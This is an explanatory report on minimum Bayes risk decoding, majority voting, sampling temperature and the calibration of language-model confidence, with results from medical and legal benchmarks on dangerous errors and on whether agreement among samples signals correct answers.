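Ordinary MBR decoding uses a single set of weights, although many slightly different sets would have fit the training data nearly as well. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) trained models using a method that records how far each weight could move without much loss of quality. They drew four versions of the model from that range and averaged the risk over all of them. An answer then scores well only if it agrees with what the other versions tend to produce.

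With the same number of comparisons, this raised a small Gemma model's score on English-to-German translation from 19.7 to 20.9 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on shared words. Training four models separately did slightly better. On summaries of news articles, a measure of factual consistency rose from 23.6 to 32.9 in the best case, though a single model trained in the ordinary way already scored 27.5. Pooling the answers of three different language models helped more, raising the German-to-English translation score from 24.6 for an average single model to 29.1, but it took nine times as many comparisons.

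Daheim and colleagues found that the gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more, and that the expected utility was useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. The method can reduce errors that depend on chance aspects of training, such as the order of the examples. But it can do little about falsehoods in the training data, because four versions trained on the same data will all have learned them.

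### Building an answer that no sample gave

Sometimes the best answer is not among the samples. Tomov and colleagues first convert each sample into a simpler form that suits the task, such as a number or a set of items. They then compute the lowest-risk answer in that form, even if no sample contained it.

When a question has several correct answers, each sample is treated as a set of items. If the loss adds one point for each missing item and one for each wrong item, the best answer includes every item that appears in at least half of the samples. For example, a patient might ask which of their medicines interact with ibuprofen. One sample names warfarin and lithium, another warfarin and methotrexate, and a third lithium and methotrexate. Each medicine appears in two of the three samples, so the answer lists all three, although no single sample did. If each sample had named only one medicine,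 different from the others, no medicine would appear in half of the samples and the answer would be an empty list.

With 20 samples per question, minimum Bayes risk decoding reduced the average number of wrong or missing items from 0.93 with greedy decoding to 0.73 for a small Gemma model, and from 0.62 to 0.53 for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The F1 score, which balances wrong items against missing ones, rose much less, from 0.556 to 0.576 for Gemma and from 0.690 to 0.698 for Qwen, so part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out doubtful items. On trivia questions with a single answer, where the method is a majority vote, its error rate was within 0.2 points of greedy decoding's for all four models tested.

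Leaving doubtful items out is a poor policy for a list of dangerous interactions, because readers will take an empty list to mean there are none, when the samples may have disagreed. Weighting errors unequally would help here too. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as listing one wrongly, the threshold for including each item falls from one half to one in eleven, so a medicine that appears in three of 20 samples goes on the list. The operator would only have to set a weight for each kind of item, rather than judge whole paragraphs.

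### What the comparisons cost

MBR decoding needs N samples, so generating the text costs about N times as much as a single answer. Because the samples don't depend on one another, a provider with enough hardware can generate them at the same time, and the user need not wait much longer. Meta pays for 16 drafts of each passage, which is cheap compared with a lawyer's time but would be expensive for a public chatbot.

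The comparisons come on top of this, and their number grows with the square of N. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. For HUMBR this adds little computation, because the software computes each embedding once and comparing two takes almost no time. A judge model has to grade every candidate against every other, which means 870 runs per question for 30 candidates. Wu and colleagues found that quality levelled off at about 20 candidates, which need only 380 runs. Ten samples from each of four models take 1,600 comparisons if the software pools them all, or 400 if it scores each model's samples separately. The method of Tomov and colleagues often avoids pairwise comparison, because it can count how many samples contain an item in one pass.

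Wu and colleagues also moved the extra computation from answering to training. They trained models on answers that MBR decoding had selected from the models' own samples, and afterwards greedy decoding was generally about as good as MBR decoding had been before. But this training builds the same utility function into the model for every question, so the operator can no longer set a high penalty for a dangerous error on one question and a low one on another.

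## Have repeated sampling and voting made medical and legal answers safer?

In tests on medical and legal questions, voting has changed few answers, and in the most detailed study it had almost no effect on dangerous errors. Most research on decoding can't show whether voting makes answers safer, because it counts all wrong answers equally.

In one radiology question, a newborn girl has an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel beside it, and the correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. An accuracy score counts two of the wrong options as equal mistakes, although one would lead doctors to plan a different operation and the other names an overlapping condition that would not by itself change her treatment.

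### Which wrong answers are dangerous

The question comes from RadSaFE-200, a benchmark of 200 text-only multiple-choice questions in radiology. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to separate high-risk errors from other wrong answers. Before any model was tested, a radiologist labelled an option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause real harm, delay or serious mismanagement. A third of the 865 options carry this label, and a wrong answer counts as a high-risk error if it is one of them.

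The study also measures confidence by sampling the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times:

confidence = 1 − H / ln(m + 1), with H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of samples that gave answer a, and m is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for unreadable answers. Confidence is 1 when all the samples match and falls as they spread out. A majority answer is dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, is a high-risk option (or an "unsafe" one, under a stricter label), and has a confidence of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 samples, at least 19 answers must match to reach that threshold, since 18 matching answers give a confidence of at most 0.798.

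Wind and colleagues ran 34 models with public weights, from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. The table gives averages over the models.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence written by an expert | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
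| Passages retrieved from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of that site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The absolute rates depend heavily on who labelled the options. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, marked 69% of the options as high-risk, while the first had marked 33%. Cohen's kappa for the two sets of labels was only 0.29. The second radiologist also marked 269 of the 289 options that the first had marked as high-risk, so they disagreed mostly about how many more options to include. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate, such as 12.0%.

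### What voting changed

For eight of the models, Wind and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a majority vote over answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The vote used 20 samples for most models, five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1.

| Condition | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, greedy | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
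| Expert evidence plus a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

Voting changed each of these figures by less than one point. The largest reduction in high-risk errors was half a point, or one question in 200 for each model. Averaged over all models and conditions, every change was smaller than half a point, with a standard error of similar size, so voting may have helped a little or not at all.

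Voting could correct little because the samples nearly always agreed. On closed-book questions, a single sample was right 79.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the vote. After voting, 9.1% of closed-book answers were high-risk errors. About three quarters of these (6.9% of all closed-book answers) also counted as dangerous overconfidence, meaning that they were systematic errors repeated in nearly all the samples.

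The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In the study, 15 of the 200 questions produced nearly half of the high-risk errors in the closed-book condition. On the worst of these, which asked for the diagnosis of a child's neurological condition, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

Confidence did little to distinguish dangerous answers from correct ones. In the closed-book condition, it averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Expert evidence widened the gap, with averages of 98.5% on correct answers and 85.4% on high-risk errors, but the few remaining high-risk errors still came with high confidence.

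However, the experiment tested a restricted form of voting. The prompt told the models to give only the letter of an option, and models that don't reason before answering could write at most ten tokens. Majority voting was designed for samples that work through a problem in different ways and may correct a slip as they go, which a model can't do if it writes only a letter. Reasoning models could write up to 4,096 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest of them, had only three votes. The result is strong evidence that voting on bare letters doesn't remove dangerous errors, but weaker evidence about voting on reasoned answers. The study also didn't test any closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

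### Three models with the same wrong answer

Voting can also combine answers from different models. Wind and colleagues chose four groups of three models in advance and took the majority of their greedy answers. On average, these groups did slightly worse than their best member on accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence.

All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of closed-book questions and 6.5% of questions with retrieved passages. If three models were each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions, including those where they chose different wrong options. Both observed rates are several times higher.

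A question that all three models get wrong would also have gone wrong with any one of them, so the paper overstates the case when it calls these synchronized failures a new failure mode that ensembles introduce. The vote does add false reassurance. With retrieved passages, the group of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 13% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9%. A hospital that sent only split votes to a doctor would have missed about 70% of this group's errors.

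### Why expert evidence helped so much more

Clean evidence cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, and all 34 models improved. Hospitals could not use this method, however, because the radiologist wrote each piece of evidence knowing the correct answer, and anyone writing such evidence for a new patient would already have to know what to do. For example, one question is about which statement on treating narrowed arteries matches current guidelines. The correct option is that a combination of two antiplatelet drugs is standard after a stent, and the evidence supplied with the question is that guidelines recommend this combination.

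Wind and colleagues treat the clean-evidence result as an upper bound on what better information could achieve. It shows that most of the models' dangerous errors came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to use it. But the models still made some high-risk errors with clean evidence, and adding one distracting sentence increased those errors by about a third.

Ordinary retrieval is a fairer comparison with voting, because an operator can deploy it. For the eight models in the voting experiment, adding retrieved passages cut high-risk errors under greedy decoding from 9.4% to 7.4%, while voting without the passages cut them by only 0.3 points. A more elaborate, multi-step search did not reliably help. Compared with no evidence, it reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 of the 34 models and increased it in 18.

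### Stable averages and unstable advice

An average can stay almost the same between runs while the advice to individual patients changes. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, tested whether models recommend cancer drugs that a tumour's mutation makes ineffective, such as imatinib for a leukaemia with the ABL1 T315I mutation. Their benchmark has 1,464 such resistance cases from five databases. For each one, a model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it.

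The main runs used temperature zero for the models that allow it. To check how much chance mattered, the researchers also ran GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 three times each at temperature 1, on 312 resistance cases and 418 comparison cases in which the drug should work. The share of resistance cases where a model endorsed the drug (by recommending or considering it) varied by at most 4.8 percentage points between runs. But all three runs agreed on only 75.6% to 88.8% of individual cases, depending on the model, so in about 11% to 24% of cases the verdict a doctor saw would depend on the run.

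Lowering the temperature would have made those verdicts more consistent, but it would not have made bad recommendations much rarer. The endorsement rate at temperature zero was within the range of the three runs at temperature 1 or within three percentage points of it. The study did not take a majority vote, so it does not show whether, when the runs split, the two that agreed were right more often than the third.

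Ashrafi and Daneshjou also supplied the database entry that described the resistance. In seven commercial models, strong recommendations of the ineffective drug then fell from between 4.5% and 22.8% of cases to between 0.3% and 3.5%. The entry nearly gave the models the answer, as clean evidence did in radiology. The models also followed false information. In cases where GPT-4o had reported resistance, telling it that it had earlier found none raised its endorsement rate from 60.5% to 95.2%. A single sentence in the prompt could therefore matter far more than which sample was chosen.

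Some of the apparent errors may be disputes between experts. A second database had assessments for 175 of the 312 resistance cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. Four models each endorsed the drug in at most 2.4% of those 41 cases. The benchmark also has no clinicians' answers for comparison, so nobody knows how often a tumour specialist would disagree with the database.

A study of real questionnaires shows even more clearly that one system can give more consistent answers than another without being much more accurate. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested how well models could predict which of 2,258 students would screen positive on the SDS, a standard questionnaire. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.1, a system based on GPT gave inconsistent answers for 23.6% of the students, while one based on Gemini did so for only 1.5%.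 Yet their most frequent answers were almost equally good, with macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the positive and negative groups) of 0.734 for GPT and 0.739 for Gemini. Lowering the temperature to zero barely helped the GPT system. On a subset of 400 students with five runs each, it was inconsistent for 15.5% at temperature zero and 16.5% at 0.1.

Studies of cancer care report equally large differences in consistency. According to the review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Liao and colleagues repeated queries about 362 breast cancer patients and found that only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. In a separate study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies used different patients and tasks, so their results don't show which model is more consistent.

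### Votes and temperatures on legal questions

Voting looks somewhat more useful on legal questions, although the evidence is older and measures only accuracy. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as domestic violence, housing and employment, mostly drawn from the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong. The researchers drew five answers per question at a temperature 0.1 above each model's default and took the most frequent answer.

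Average accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 models. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4. Accuracy barely changed for models whose answers hardly varied, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Vicuna-7B, a weak model with very unstable answers, gained the most, but the even weaker Vicuna-13B lost 0.6 points.

Cao and colleagues conclude that weak models may not benefit from voting, but the results for the two Vicuna models conflict on this point. Only 43% of Vicuna-7B's samples were right, yet at least one of its five answers was right on 75% of questions. Its errors must have been scattered enough for the right answer to win the vote fairly often.

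The smaller gains should be treated with some caution. The paper also reports that GPT-4o gave at least three correct answers out of five on 82.8% of questions. A vote over those five answers would be right on all of these questions, but the reported accuracy with voting is only 81.2%. The two figures must come from different samples or different scoring, and the 1.6-point gap between them is larger than a gain of 0.8 points. The benchmark also treats every wrong choice as illegal without grading how much damage it would do, so an error that makes a tenant miss an appeal deadline counts the same as one about the name of a tribunal.

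*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) examined temperature instead, using the qualifying exam for European patent attorneys. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best at a temperature of 0.3, where they gave nearly identical answers on every run. At 0.1 and below, answers were almost perfectly repeatable but occasionally less accurate. At 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave five different sets of answers when asked repeatedly to judge the same four statements true or false.

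However, the temperature test used only those four statements, which came from one exam question picked at random and reused at every setting, so a single changed verdict moves accuracy by 25 points. That is too little evidence for choosing the temperature of a legal service. The experiment is more useful as an illustration that repeatable answers can still be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B reached perfect agreement at temperature 0.3, but in the main exam, at temperature 1, it got 50% of the true-or-false statements right, the same as guessing.

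### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer among the options and gives the model no chance to leave out something important, request a missing fact or give advice that the examiners didn't anticipate. In RadSaFE-200, 31% of the questions have no high-risk option, so a model can't make a high-risk error on them even if it badly misinterprets the case.

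Model rankings can also change with the question format. In SafeLawBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on multiple-choice questions but third on 1,106 open-ended ones, where GPT-4o judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth on the multiple-choice questions and first on the open-ended ones. Cao and colleagues tested voting only on the multiple-choice questions.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and models wrote free-text recommendations. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or treatment.

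Majority voting could make omissions more common. Suppose a patient needs a urine culture and the model includes it in 40% of its sampled plans. If the system keeps only the actions that appear in most of five plans, the chance of including the test falls from 40% to 32%, and with fifteen plans it falls to 21%. As with the lists of drug interactions, a lower threshold would bring back the missing test, but probably some unnecessary ones as well.

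*EvidenceRL* (2026) shows how voting on free text can work. The software draws ten answers per patient at a temperature of 0.9 and extracts five diagnoses from each. It then uses embeddings to group names with similar meanings and ranks the groups mainly by how many of the ten answers mention them. The top five become the final list. For each diagnosis on it, the software keeps the longest explanation from the answers that ranked it first or second, though the longest explanation isn't necessarily sound. Grouping by meaning handles differences in wording, but a rare and dangerous diagnosis that only two answers mention can still drop off the list.

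Models can also discuss a case instead of voting on it, and there are some signs that this helps. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues report that teams of AI models did better than general-purpose models working alone. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared 12 single models with three councils of four, each chaired by a model, on 100 written eye cases, and included harm among its secondary outcomes. Better results from discussion aren't evidence for voting, because in a discussion one model can point out a test that another forgot, which can't happen in a vote. Models in a discussion may also adopt each other's false conclusions. The models in the genomic study readily adopted a false conclusion attributed to them, although that study didn't test conclusions attributed to others.

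The closest counterpart in legal work is Meta's trial of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Experts judged the drafts, but they did not assess what happened when anyone relied on them.

Refusing to answer isn't safe either. In the NOHARM cases, taking no action could have caused severe harm 37% of the time, more often than following the worst model's advice.

Better advice helps only if it reaches the patient. In a randomized study with 101 American doctors, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans compared with conventional resources. But the doctors often left out useful recommendations the model gave them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

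## Does agreement among samples show how likely an answer is to be right?

Answers with higher agreement among samples are more likely to be right, but the link is weak on hard questions and changes with the sampling temperature. An operator who can't remove all of a model's errors can still try to warn users about the answers most likely to be wrong. Agreement is the obvious signal to use because a system that votes has already counted it.

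### Scoring a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over all bins b

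Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For 100 invented answers, the sum looks like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.13, so confidence misses accuracy by 13 percentage points on average.

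The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A score can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 60%, its ECE is zero, but nobody could use the score to decide which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0 for a score that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. AUROC measures this separation directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

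Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, show that two confidence measures can have similar AUROC but very different calibration. They compared the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events with the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The two had almost the same AUROC, 0.758 and 0.756, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, about half the 0.093 for stated confidence.

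### Three sources of confidence

One source is token probability, the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. It is usually averaged over the tokens so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Token probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording was, which is why Bahuguna's entropy gate failed on GPQA. A variant called P(True) uses the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

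Agreement, the second source, requires several samples. A system that produces a single greedy answer has no agreement score, so Wind and colleagues could measure dangerous overconfidence in radiology only for answers chosen by vote.

The third source is the confidence the model states in its answer, such as "probably" or "I am 90% sure". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

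Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, tends to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this tuning. It raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the question into the models' chat format added another 2.7 points to the error.

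### Two things called temperature

Sampling temperature affects which tokens the software draws. Temperature scaling corrects the confidence scores attached to answers without changing the answers. After training, an operator collects questions with known answers and fits one number, also written T, that makes the scores match the outcomes as closely as possible. When there are two possible outcomes, the correction divides the logarithm of the odds by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

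Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. Unlike a lower sampling temperature, it doesn't make answers more repeatable either.

### The same answers with worse calibration

A change in decoding can damage calibration without changing any final answer. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, decided by one token, and a model gives the right answer to question A in 90% of samples and the wrong answer to question B in 60%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, as before, which raises agreement on both questions. With many samples, the vote returns the same two answers at every temperature.

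| Temperature | Agreement on A (right) | Agreement on B (wrong) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 99.98% | 83.5% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

An operator sampling at temperature 1 might send any question with less than 80% agreement to a person. That rule catches question B at temperature 1 but lets it through at 0.25, even though the answer is the same wrong one. The operator could raise the threshold to 90%, but this only works with plenty of samples. With five samples, all five give the wrong answer to B about 8% of the time at temperature 1 and 41% of the time at 0.25. At temperature zero, no threshold can separate the two questions.

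An operator can avoid the problem by serving a low-temperature answer and drawing a separate set of samples at temperature 1 to see how many match it. This takes as much compute as voting.

Few experiments have measured calibration before and after a change of decoding rule, and most of those changed only the temperature. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten forecasts on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose, average agreement fell from 66% to 30%. The accuracy of a single forecast stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6 and ended at 33%, while stated confidence stayed near 50%, which was consistently too high. Agreement was therefore 29 points above accuracy at the lowest temperature and 3 points below it at the highest. The two must have matched at some temperature in between, where the model would have looked well calibrated on average, but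 that match had more to do with the temperature than with the model.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers. These graders were worst calibrated at temperature zero, and most were best calibrated at 0.7. Agreement among samples overstated accuracy for the Llama models and GPT-OSS-20B but understated it for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a correction fitted to one model could worsen another's calibration. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) found that the decoding rule also affected how well token probabilities flagged errors, and that the best rule could change with the stage of training.

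In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models repeatedly to estimate each model's accuracy on each question, then compared confidence scores with those accuracies. Lowering the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1 to 0.25 barely changed its average accuracy on a set of trivia questions, from 65.1% to 65.7%. But accuracy on a typical question shifted by about 14 points, and the Brier score of the model's stated confidence worsened from 0.120 to 0.186.

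The paper describes calibration as stable across temperatures. That is fair for school-level maths, where the same score rose from 0.025 to 0.028, and the ranking of confidence methods also mostly stayed the same. For the trivia questions, an increase of more than half seems too large to call stable.

The share of samples that agree on an answer can understate how likely a majority vote is to be right. If the right answer to a two-option question appears in 60% of samples, one random sample has a 60% chance of being right. A vote over many samples is almost certain to be right, so its confidence score should be near 100%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this kind of underconfidence in base models (models without chatbot training) that reasoned through maths problems step by step. Their most frequent answers were nearly always right, but agreement was well below 100%.

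Taking more samples measures agreement more precisely, but it doesn't make agreement a better sign that an answer is right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Olmo-3-7B was right only 1.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 samples improved the Brier score of its agreement from 0.161 to 0.114, while a probe trained on similar questions scored 0.013. For gpt-oss-20b on the trivia questions, agreement did slightly worse with 20 samples than with five. But probes often fail on unfamiliar subjects. One trained on school maths scored 0.604 on SimpleQA, much worse than random guessing.

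### An audit of agreement

The largest direct test is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit that Kaihua Ding published in July 2026. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The audit compared a smaller model with a larger one, direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, and the middle-sized model with the largest. Each of these three comparisons had two conditions and used both benchmarks, for a total of twelve cells.

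Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve cells, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlations were higher on AIME, where wrong answers can be spread over a thousand numbers instead of three options.

The table shows the results for GPQA.

| Comparison | Model | Vote accuracy | Correlation | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of these, wrong | ECE |
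|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium | GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Small or medium | GPT-4.1 mini | 51% | 0.30 | 67% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Direct or reasoned | mini, direct | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% | 0.30 |
| Direct or reasoned | mini, reasoned | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| Medium or large | GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| Medium or large | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

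A system that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have let through a wrong answer about half the time with GPT-4.1 or nano. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than mini's but no more accurate, so choosing the more consistent model would not have improved accuracy.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for current systems. GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It scored 48%, well below the 67% that gpt-oss-20b averaged on the same benchmark in tests by Yang and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning cut mini's share of wrong high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys.

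Newer models did better but showed a similar pattern. Ding ran three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for the larger Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of the questions. The samples are few, and Ding couldn't control the temperature.

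Some of the agreement reflected the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose "D" less often than they should have, whichever option it labelled. An operator could shuffle the options between samples so that a preference for a letter would show up as disagreement. Free-text advice has no option letters, but the order in which a user lists two drugs might have a similar effect.

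### Agreement between different models

A second model from another company seems like a better check than more samples from the first model. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each Claude model on 46 shared questions.

| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

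The "chance" figures allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The overlap was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus (p = 0.07). The two companies' models agreed on 22 to 29 of the questions (48% to 63%), depending on the Claude model. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet shared ten errors, so when they agreed, they were wrong about 35% to 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1 and Opus, the figure was 21% to 27%. This is better than GPT-4.1's agreement with itself, but far from independent confirmation.

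Agreement did help save computation. In a simulation, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well, reaching at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when mini answered every question.

Stated confidence and P(True) were no better than agreement at predicting correctness on 50 GPQA questions. The correlation was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with wide margins of error. Averaging the three rankings left the correlation almost unchanged but reduced expected calibration error from 0.30 for agreement alone to 0.13.

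### Where agreement is well calibrated

Agreement seems to be a much better guide to accuracy on many ordinary short-answer questions. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) of plain voting was 0.044 on trivia, 0.070 on school maths, 0.076 on harder maths, 0.092 on general exam questions and 0.137 on multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions.

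The school maths result is not very informative, because the vote was right 92% of the time and any score that was usually near 90% would have done well. The harder maths result is more impressive, because the vote was right on only about half of those problems. Agreement must have been lower on many of the problems the model got wrong. Error was highest on the misconceptions, where we would expect a model to repeat the same wrong answer.

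Oh and Lee's method extends voting to long answers, where exact matches are rare. It adds six special "summary" tokens to the end of each finished answer and runs the model over them to get an embedding of the answer. They trained only these tokens, so that answers with the same conclusion end up close together and answers with different conclusions end up far apart. The method returns the answer most similar to the others, giving extra weight to close matches so that outliers don't pull the choice towards a compromise. This adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate ten answers.

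On open-ended questions about misconceptions, the method picked an answer from the largest group 93% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 81% for Universal Self-Consistency. But only 43.5% of its answers were truthful, compared with 44.2% for Universal Self-Consistency and 39.9% for single answers, so finding the consensus more reliably didn't make it more truthful. Its ECE was 0.217 on these questions and 0.170 on programming tasks, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 22 and 17 percentage points. The paper calls these confidence estimates well calibrated, which seems generous, even though the gap was more than 30 points for the other method it tested on long answers.

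There is reason to expect agreement to be calibrated in base models, because they learn to imitate the distribution of text. A base model that is unsure between two answers should produce each in proportion to its chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement was well calibrated in base models that answered directly, even very small ones, but either chatbot training or step-by-step reasoning could make it poorly calibrated. Most products that answer medical or legal questions use one or both.

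### Ranking questions and ranking answers

An operator can use a confidence score to decide which questions to pass to a person, or which of several answers to the same question to return, but a score that works well for the first task can be useless for the second.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If every answer to an easy question gets a confidence score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated and show which questions a person should check. But all the answers to any one question have the same score, so weighting a vote by these scores doesn't change its result.

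Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), weights each vote by the model's confidence in that particular answer:

weight of answer i = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

Here cᵢ is the confidence in sample i. T is another "temperature", which sets how heavily confidence counts compared with how often an answer appears. When T is very large, all the weights are equal and the result is a majority vote. When T is close to zero, the result is the answer from the most confident sample.

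Weighting the votes could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-option question, a plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If each right answer counted twice as much as each wrong one, fewer than ten would be enough. The real scores separated right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly than in this example. The table shows averages over nine models and four sets of questions, with ten samples per question.

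| Source of the confidence score | ECE after temperature scaling | Right answer scores higher than a wrong one to the same question | Samples saved compared with plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, and it was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Even P(True) ranked the right answer first only 62% of the time.

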